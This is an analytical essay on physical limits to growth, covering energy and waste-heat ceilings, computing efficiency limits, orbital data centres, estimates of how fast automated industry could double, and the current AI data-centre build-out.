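World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy projects growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. People now use about 18 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts), and the Earth intercepts nearly 10,000 times as much sunlight, about 173,000 terawatts. At Murphy's rate, demand would exceed all of that sunlight in about 400 years, the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way after 2,400. Collecting the galaxy's output by then would be impossible, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

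Larger collectors would help little. Murphy calculated on his blog Do the Math that capturing the 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects would allow only 16 more years of growth. A 4-millimetre-thick shell of panels around the Sun at the Earth's distance would take as much material as the whole Earth.

Nuclear fusion doesn't depend on sunlight, but it would still heat the planet. Nearly all the energy people use becomes heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet warms until it radiates as much as it receives. With 2.3% growth, Murphy finds that the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

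He doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down. The calculation proves that growth in energy use on Earth has to end, but not how it will end.

### Whether output could grow without more energy

Output could keep growing on a constant energy supply if each unit took less and less energy. Murphy thinks this would not last long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps give about a third of the light that the theoretical limit allows. Once efficiency gains ran out, growth would have to come from activities that use few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art.

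Suppose food, energy and materials make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing. If total output kept growing by 2.3% a year, their share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. People would then pay almost nothing for essentials, even though nobody could produce more of them. Murphy finds this absurd, since one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. He therefore expects the share to stop falling at some point. If it stopped at 25%, the economy would double and then stop growing.

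The economist Robin Hanson answered an earlier version of this argument, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue that Murphy posted on his blog in 2012. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the physical share of spending need not fall. In the Cobb-Douglas function, which Nordhaus also used, energy always takes the same share of income. If that share is 5% and everything else grows a thousandfold, output grows about 700-fold on the same amount of energy. The price of energy, measured in goods, rises by the same factor, so nobody could buy up the supply for next to nothing.

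Hanson's reply refutes the argument about free energy, but only by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, output has a cap, and energy's share of spending rises as output approaches it. Murphy could therefore be right that growth would stop, but the reason would be that energy became too expensive rather than too cheap.

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, argued that people could keep creating value without using more energy. Someone in a simulated world could receive better and better virtual goods, and average living standards would rise even if other people refused to join. He also pointed out that air is finite and essential, yet free. That example is weak because there is far more air than anyone can breathe, whereas energy at its ceiling would be scarce. His stronger point is that economists' growth models describe decades, so a limit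 400 years away doesn't contradict them.

Neither economist thinks growth can last forever. Hanson expects steeply diminishing returns to new ideas. Smith thinks people will eventually be satisfied, perhaps by using technology to change their own desires.

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts an outer limit on growth in value as well as energy. He calculates that at 2% annual growth the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The economy would reach that size in less than 250 years at 100% annual growth, and in about 620 years at 30%.

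Some readers objected that value doesn't need matter. Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, supposes for the sake of argument that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a perfect year, each second of it worth as much as the world now produces annually. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better. He says he never meant this as a proof, but it shifts the burden to anyone who expects growth to continue for 10,000 years, when the present rate is only a couple of centuries old.

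### Five ceilings and a growth rate of 15%

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how much sooner AI could bring physical limits. They express the time to reach any ceiling as

t = k/r

where r is the growth rate of energy demand. For a ceiling on yearly use, k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by present use, which they take as 633 exajoules a year. Because of the logarithm, a ceiling ten times higher adds only 2.3 to k, or about 15 years at 15% growth. The table gives k at that rate.

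| Ceiling | k | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 22.0 | 680 | 147 |
| Use equals the whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to new stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 35.5 | 1,343 | 237 |

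The oceans contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. This deuterium holds over twenty million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium that people could still extract, but it would last only 147 years if energy use grew 15% a year.

The last ceiling applies to a civilisation that already uses all the Sun's output and spreads outwards in a sphere, collecting energy from each star it reaches. For its energy supply to grow at a rate r, the sphere's radius X must grow at a rate r/3, so its edge moves at a speed of rX/3. The edge reaches the speed of light when X is 3/r light years. At 15% annual growth, that limit is only 20 light years from home.

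The striking result is boiling in 67 years, but it applies the growth rate of data centres to all the energy in the world. Data centres' power demand grew by about 15% a year over five years. They used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. That is 1.5 exajoules, or 0.24% of the world's energy use. If only this part grew at 15%, it would take

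ln(633/1.5)/0.15 ≈ 40 years

to match what the whole world uses now. Boiling would then be about 107 years away. Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation that separates the two, with AI growing at 15% and other demand at 2%. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200. Their formula would put these dates at about 2085 and 2170.

A smaller error makes the predicted boiling date five years too late. Their k of 10.0 corresponds to a starting temperature of about −18 °C, the Earth's temperature without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 15 °C gives a k of 9.3.

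The 40-year correction matters less than the assumption that growth never slows. Over 107 years, 15% growth multiplies energy use about nine-million-fold. Both the formula and the simulation hold the growth rate fixed, even during a shortage. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that might slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Their result therefore shows that 15% growth must end within about a century, but not whether demand would level off or overshoot.

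### Harm long before boiling

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out that people could not survive on Earth long before the surface reached 100 °C. The astrophysicist Amedeo Balbi and the astrobiologist Manasvi Lingam have calculated how much heat it would take to cause serious damage. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, balance incoming and outgoing energy for the planet as a whole. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and human energy use adds about 0.04. If waste heat raises the total by a fraction x, the average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) rises by

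ΔT = 288 × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

Energy use 60 times today's would add 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of absorbed sunlight, so x is 0.01 and the Earth would warm by about 0.7 °C. The same formula gives the other rows below. The last column starts from the 1.5 exajoules that data centres alone use.

| Warming | Energy use (today = 1) | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 15%, all energy | Years at 15%, data centres only |
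|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 60 | 178 | 27 | 68 |
| 6 °C | 510 | 271 | 42 | 82 |
| 12 °C | 1,050 | 302 | 46 | 87 |
| 42 °C | 4,300 | 363 | 56 | 96 |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 10,800 | 403 | 62 | 102 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for most mammals, including people. With about 42 °C of warming, so much water vapour may enter the upper atmosphere that the planet starts losing its oceans to space.

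These temperatures are probably too low, since the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. For the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming from a projected level of waste heat, whereas detailed climate simulations gave 0.44–0.54 °C. Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, and the world has warmed by more than 1 °C. Waste heat of 2.4 watts per square metre would therefore probably cause well over 0.7 °C of warming in the long run.

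Waste heat is a minor cause of warming today, but the "6.5-year countdown" in Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) obscures this. They estimate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10^23 joules before it has warmed by 1.5 °C, and they divide this by the 2.19 × 10^22 joules it currently gains each year. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of that gain. Data centres' heat is about one part in 15,000 of it, so the countdown would be almost the same without AI. Zhu and Zhu add that runaway AI growth could shorten it to four or five years. Even to shorten it to five, AI would have to release an average of about 6,500 exajoules a year, ten times the world's energy use.

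Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from dark panels that absorb light the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that this extra heat is at most 30% of the energy produced if the panels are perfectly efficient. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so on bright desert they can add more heat than the electricity they supply, and on dark ground almost none. Solar power on Earth also cannot exceed the sunlight that reaches the planet. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C.

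Even after growth had pushed waste heat past a safe level, the planet would cool again if people used less energy, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time after emissions stop. But the upper ocean takes a decade or more to warm, and at 15% growth, heat output rises about 4.5-fold in ten years. Most of the warming from a given level of energy use could therefore arrive after energy use had grown far beyond that level.

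### The least energy a computation can use

More efficient computers would put off these ceilings, but there is a limit to how efficient they can get. When a computer resets a bit to 0, it erases whatever the bit held before, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to release some heat in exchange. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the k above) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

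Current language models use far more energy than this limit requires. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token, the piece of a word in which such models read and write. Erasing the roughly 12 bits that represent a token would take about 3 × 10^−20 joules, so they put the gap at a factor of 5 × 10^19. Engineers can't expect gains on that scale, because the comparison counts only the bits in the answer. The model carries out around 10^12 operations to choose each token, and each operation erases many more bits.

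A more useful estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the technology behind almost all current chips. They estimated the lowest energy at which such a chip could carry out one simple operation on 4-bit numbers:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy for charging the wires between them, which depends on the wires' capacitance per metre C, their average length L and the voltage V. A transistor at Landauer's limit would lose its data to random thermal motion, so reliable switching needs Q to be roughly 10 to 100 times higher. Ho and colleagues assumed that an operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches.

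They drew values at random from plausible ranges and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. After adjusting for numerical precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Sharma gives about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule for Nvidia's 2026 chip at its best, so the estimated maximum is still about 190 times higher.

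At the past pace of a doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would take about 20 years. If computing grew faster than that pace, the gain would delay an energy ceiling by less than 20 years. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year on a fixed power supply, it would use up the whole gain in under six years.

Other kinds of hardware might allow further efficiency gains. Sharma estimates that the human brain does 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second on about 20 watts, which would make it 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as AI chips in normal use. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, a way around Landauer's limit.

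In a reversible computation, the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Such a computation erases no information, so the limit doesn't apply, and physicists know of no other fundamental minimum on the energy it must lose as heat. Reversible computing would need circuits that recover their energy instead of losing it as heat at every switch. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out because they would require a substantial redesign.

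Even without them, the heat ceiling leaves a lot of room for AI. Sharma calculates that all the energy people now use could run the equivalent of about 2 billion human brains, give or take a factor of ten, if it went into computing at a realistic 10^12 operations per joule. With 60 times the energy and chips 200 times as efficient, the total would be 24 trillion, or about 3,000 for every person alive.

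### Data centres in space

Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Google plans to launch satellites carrying AI chips as early as 2027. Panels in space can catch sunlight that would have missed the Earth, and satellites can radiate most of their heat away from the Earth, so the ceilings on sunlight and heat would not apply in the same way.

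SpaceX has the largest plan. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that the company applied in February 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Its head, Elon Musk, calculated that launching a million tonnes a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing each year. That is about twice the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024. In October 2025 Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

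Musk's figure of 100 gigawatts per million tonnes of satellites implies 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which may be optimistic. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that data centres in orbit are feasible but will not automatically be cheaper than those on the ground. Its cost figures imply about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so a million tonnes would provide 25 gigawatts.

Much of a satellite's weight comes from the equipment that gets rid of heat. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A flat plate at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a megawatt of computing needs at least 1,100 square metres of radiator. It also needs about 3,300 square metres of solar panel, if the panels turn 22% of the sunlight into electricity. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but chips work badly when hot. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference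 via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by putting the chips between the solar panel and the radiator, in a single sheet.

Zhu and Zhu doubt that moving computers into orbit would relieve the Earth of much heat, partly because launches take energy, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. A rocket like SpaceX's Starship burns about ten kilograms of methane for every kilogram it carries to orbit. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of power it uses, the heat from the fuel equals about nine months of its power use. Over five years, the satellite would release several times more heat in space than its launch released on Earth. This leaves out the heat from manufacturing, which data centres on the ground also cause.

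Launch rates would limit growth long before the Sun's output did. Musk sees a path to launching a terawatt of satellite capacity a year from Earth. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5 terawatts, about a quarter of the power the world uses now.

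## Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow

Physical limits on energy use are so high that growth could reach them this century only if it became far faster than it has ever been. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of four online articles, researcher Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates that physical output could double every year or two if AI and robots did all the work using the production methods of 2017. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double.

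### How fast industry can copy itself

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

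The US tables show, for example, how much steel and electricity go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other government statistics show how much machinery and building space each industry needs, and how fast these wear out. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computers, which industry also has to build. He then calculated the maximum reinvestment growth rate, the fastest rate at which physical capital could grow if the economy reinvested everything it made.

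The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes a single all-purpose good. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of capital, and needs b dollars of capital in place. The remainder can become new capital, so the maximum rate is

G = (1 − a − d)/b

If a is 0.50, d is 0.07 and b is 0.70, G is 0.61 a year and output doubles in 1.1 years. With 398 industries, a, b and d become tables, A, B and D, and x is the list of what each industry produces. The equation becomes

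(I − A − D)x = GBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after replacing materials and worn-out capital. The right side is how much of it the economy needs in order to grow at rate G. Solving the equation gives both the maximum rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

In that mix, machinery rises from 1% of US output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because goods made entirely by machines would become so cheap that today's prices would mean little.

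### Doubling times with existing methods

The table gives Binder's results as he added each complication to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's factory hours (years) | Working around the clock, with maintenance stops (years) | Working every hour of the week (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
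| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour. That work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, that a computer needs 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time without delays rises from 11 months to 18. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates the effect he calculated.

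Delays slow growth because an unfinished factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been used to produce more. The table is based on average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder finds that even with a two-year delay on buildings, the economy would double in about 1.4 years, not counting other delays.

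The most doubtful row is the last. It uses a standard economic formula for how much people choose to save,

g = (G − ρ)/θ

where g is actual growth, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results correspond to ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, which implies that people put about 55% of output into expansion. The United States invests about 18% of its GDP, and much of that only replaces worn-out capital. If an automated economy reinvested 20%, it would grow at roughly 0.2 × 0.59, or 0.12 a year, and double in about six years. That would be remarkable, but well short of explosive growth, which would take reinvestment of about 45%.

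Binder expects high saving because the returns would be enormous and rivals would compete. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect a race between countries or companies to raise saving, but a weaker reason to expect 55% saving without a race.

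### Poorer ores and less oil

Binder also tested the mechanism that ends growth in World3's standard run, the rising share of capital that goes to mining. When he doubled the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output, maximum growth fell from 0.79 a year to 0.70. Raising that capital requirement twentyfold cut maximum growth to 0.17 a year, a doubling time of about four years.

In World3, industry is already shrinking by the time mining's share of capital has risen from 5% to 50%, about a 19-fold rise in mining capital relative to other capital. Binder's economy keeps growing under similar pressure mainly because it reinvests everything instead of 37%. A high reinvestment rate therefore lets growth continue despite depletion, but also uses up the deposits faster.

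Copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock per tonne of metal, which roughly doubles the capital needed. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy means mining about as much copper as people have mined so far.

| Size of economy (today = 1) | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne (today = 1) |
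|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals rather than in grains that miners can separate out, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The geologist Brian Skinner called this the mineralogical barrier. The tenfold row may be too optimistic, because ten times as much copper in use would require about 7 billion tonnes of new metal, while estimates of all remaining deposits, including undiscovered ones, come to 5 to 6 billion.

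Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Iron, the main metal in a growing economy, is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings.

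Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's capital took about 500 billion barrels, so quadrupling the economy would take about 1,500 billion more, or all the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for longer. But burning that much coal would do catastrophic damage to the climate, so Binder expects a switch to electricity.

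### Power plants as the slowest part

An energy source cannot expand faster than it repays the energy that went into it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if it used all its energy to make more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth each day. In general,

G ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time. The same bound applies to any industry that uses its own product, such as steelmaking.

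Binder estimates that, with the current mix of fuels, a power industry working around the clock would repay its own inputs in about a month, roughly as fast as the machine tool industry. If all power came from ordinary solar panels, the power industry's payback time would rise to 1.6 years, while that of machine tools would stay at about a month. Electricity would then limit the growth of everything else to 64% a year, and the whole economy would take at least about 1.4 years to double.

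Storing power for the night slows growth further. Using projected costs for 2030, Binder put the maximum growth rate at 0.68 a year with solar panels alone, 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Binder accepts that four hours of storage is too little to last a night. If each extra four hours lengthened the doubling time by the same amount, twelve hours of storage would cut the rate to about 0.27, a doubling time of two and a half years before counting any delays or consumption. This is a rough extrapolation, and a grid with some wind or nuclear power would need less storage. Still, batteries look like a bigger obstacle to fast growth than metal ores.

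### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the second article, Binder calculated the fastest way for the present American economy to reach that mix without anyone's consumption falling. Electricity is the slowest major industry to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

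In a simplified version of the model, investors divert part of the economy's output to a separate automated sector. Diverting 13% of GDP, about what the United States spends on physical capital, doubles total output in about five years. Even diverting 0.1% doubles it in about twelve, because the sector soon expands almost entirely by reinvesting its own output.

### Faster methods

Companies chose today's production methods because workers are expensive, so Binder thinks automated industry could improve on them even without new inventions. It would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It could also make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again because they need less capital per unit of output. Since 1947, American industries have come to need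 more capital per unit of output as they replaced workers with machines, and this has more than halved the economy's maximum growth rate.

Taking these changes together, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the earlier ones because it combines parts of the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 that have never operated together.

At such speeds, delays become the main obstacle. Let k be the growth rate without delays and L the time that new capital takes to start work. The actual rate G then satisfies

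G = k·e^(−GL)

With k at 2 a year and a half-year construction delay, G is 1.13 a year, so industry doubles in about seven months, compared with four without the delay. Doubling productivity, so that k is 4, raises G only to 1.71. Further improvements in productivity help less and less unless construction also gets quicker.

### A power system designed to copy itself

In the last article, Binder designed a solar power system with the shortest energy payback time he could find. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and they last about 25 years. Binder's panels would need to last only one year. Each would be a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystal that works in very thin cells. Robots would unroll the film across the ground and staple it down.

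At a sunny site the film would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Aluminium lines would carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge, would supply power at night. Making the whole system would take about 0.9 million joules for each watt it delivers, and it would deliver that much energy in 10.4 days.

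The factories that make the system also take energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are, and the less they have produced to justify that energy. Counting them raises the payback time to 10.4 + 154G days, where G is growth per day, so the fastest possible growth satisfies

G(10.4 + 154G) = 1

The calculated growth rate is 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to build factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days, and slow transport could lengthen it to about a month.

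Nobody has built such a system, and several of its parts are unproven. Laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency, but companies don't yet make them on a large scale. Researchers have run the proposed battery catalyst for hundreds of hours, but it would need to last 8,760 to get through a year. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate the weight and construction time of the 36 kinds of factory it needs. By those estimates, most would take two to three weeks to build, far less than any large plant today. If the factories were as capital-heavy as today's, the system would double in about 32 days instead of 13.

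The main limitation of the calculation is that it covers only the energy supply. Binder notes that robots and chips have longer supply chains and could be slower to expand, but that their speed is harder to work out from physics. The doubling time of weeks is therefore a limit set by energy, and the economy as a whole could grow much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* argues that people rarely work out how hard a futuristic technology would be to develop. Binder has worked out how much energy his system would require, but not how long it would take to develop.

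### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimated a doubling time of about a year for robots that make more robots, which they placed in the middle of a longer sequence.

Before robots are good enough, AI would direct human workers through phones or other devices. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a doubling from more productive individuals, a tripling from better-run companies, and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs.

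Binder's data suggest that this estimate is too high. He cites statistics showing that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes AI could close only a third of that gap. Extra workers also need machines, and running every existing American plant every hour of the week would only about double today's output.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate on the ratio of American manufacturing's annual output to the value of its physical capital. The ratio is about one half, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run factories better. The estimate assumes that all output is reinvested in growth, a point raised in a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. If only about 20% were reinvested, as happens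 today, each doubling would take five times as long.

Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots that cost half as much multiply twice as fast. If costs halve every three doublings and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and so on.

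The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that are built from very small parts and copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence is mostly biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks, but flies cannot build industrial facilities such as steel mills. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* also objected that the energy needed to make solar panels would limit how fast solar-powered factories could multiply. In Binder's design, that limit is weeks for any system that has to store power and send it over long distances.

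### Chips, customers and governments

Computer chips may be the hardest products to scale up. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, even human-level AI with robot bodies might raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20–30% over two to three years. A single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and its output is limited. Chipmaking also involves thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real wafers through the factory to find out why chips fail.

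Binder, who posts online as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that industry could make up for long delays by building more capacity. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy. He also suggested that older kinds of chip would be easier to mass-produce.

Chips, like energy, could still be a bottleneck despite their small share of output. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chipmaking in detail and that his tables might hide a problem within a broader industry. This objection would be much weaker if robots needed only older chips or much less computing than he assumes.

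Hammond also objected that nobody would buy so much output. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is three or four doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on new desires or on buyers other than consumers, such as governments in an arms race.

Some tasks might still need people. Binder assumes that workers would move into those tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed in one of their cases. If one task in 20 needed people, output could then rise 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short.

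Governments could also refuse to host automated industry. Binder thinks that would delay growth more than prevent it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its host far richer. If one state banned the robots, investors would go to another. This argument is less convincing if chips come from a handful of suppliers, since the few governments that control those suppliers could block everyone else. Land use is also a local decision, and solar farms on the scale Binder considers would displace farms, forests and people.

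Grilo (2026), commenting on the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is true of the input-output calculation, which rules out the claim that factories inherently multiply too slowly for such an explosion but assumes full automation.

### How many doublings are left

If Binder's solar film covered all the land on Earth, it would deliver about 6,000 terawatts at 40 watts per square metre. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, so energy use could grow 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings. The table gives the time this would take at three of the speeds above, once the economy has shifted towards growth.

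| Power supply | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Years if output doubles every 1.2 years | Every 2.2 years | Every 6 years (20% reinvested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 2.3 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| 600 terawatts (a tenth of all land) | 4.9 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| 6,000 terawatts (all land) | 8.2 | 10 | 18 | 49 |

The slow start from today's economy would add a few years, so the first two estimates for all land become roughly 14 and 20 years after full automation. If every three doublings of experience halved the doubling time, as Davidson and Hadshar suppose, eight doublings would take about five years. At the speed in Binder's solar system scenario, the same eight doublings would take months.

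The amount of available land has little effect on the number of possible doublings. Excluding nine-tenths of the land removes just over three doublings, and adding solar panels on all the oceans would allow fewer than two more. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, which might add another one or two. Efficiency gains in heavy industry would help less, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

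At about 100 terawatts, solar panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though industry could take iodine from seawater and use panels without caesium. By Binder's figures, the panels would also use up the known nickel deposits on land at about 1,350 terawatts, or after six doublings. Covering all land with panels would take about 5 billion tonnes of copper, roughly all that geologists expect to find.

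As with the lily pond, there would be little warning before the land ran out, since half of it would still be free one doubling time earlier. Growth might continue in space, but rocket launch capacity would limit its speed at first.

Stopping would also be difficult for an economy built to grow. In the single-good example above, 43 cents of every dollar of output goes into expansion and only 7 cents into replacing worn-out capital. When growth ends, demand for that 43 cents' worth of machinery and construction disappears unless people find another use for the output in time. Binder's equation cannot show whether they would, because it has no limits on land and assumes growth continues at a constant rate forever.

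## Limits observed in the current AI build-out

Binder's automated economy doesn't exist yet, but companies are already building data centres for AI at a comparable speed. They are running short of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips. So far these shortages have delayed many projects but haven't clearly slowed construction overall.

### How fast the build-out is growing

Sales of AI computing power are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales of Google's chips show no such lull. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, their supplier, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

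The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of the largest site rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 megawatts in June 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every ten months. An Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has since become the largest. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

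Planned sites suggest slower growth. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the record capacity will have taken about 17 months to double. But the ranking includes only sites where construction has started, and companies can build a gigawatt site in two years or less, so another company could still overtake Microsoft.

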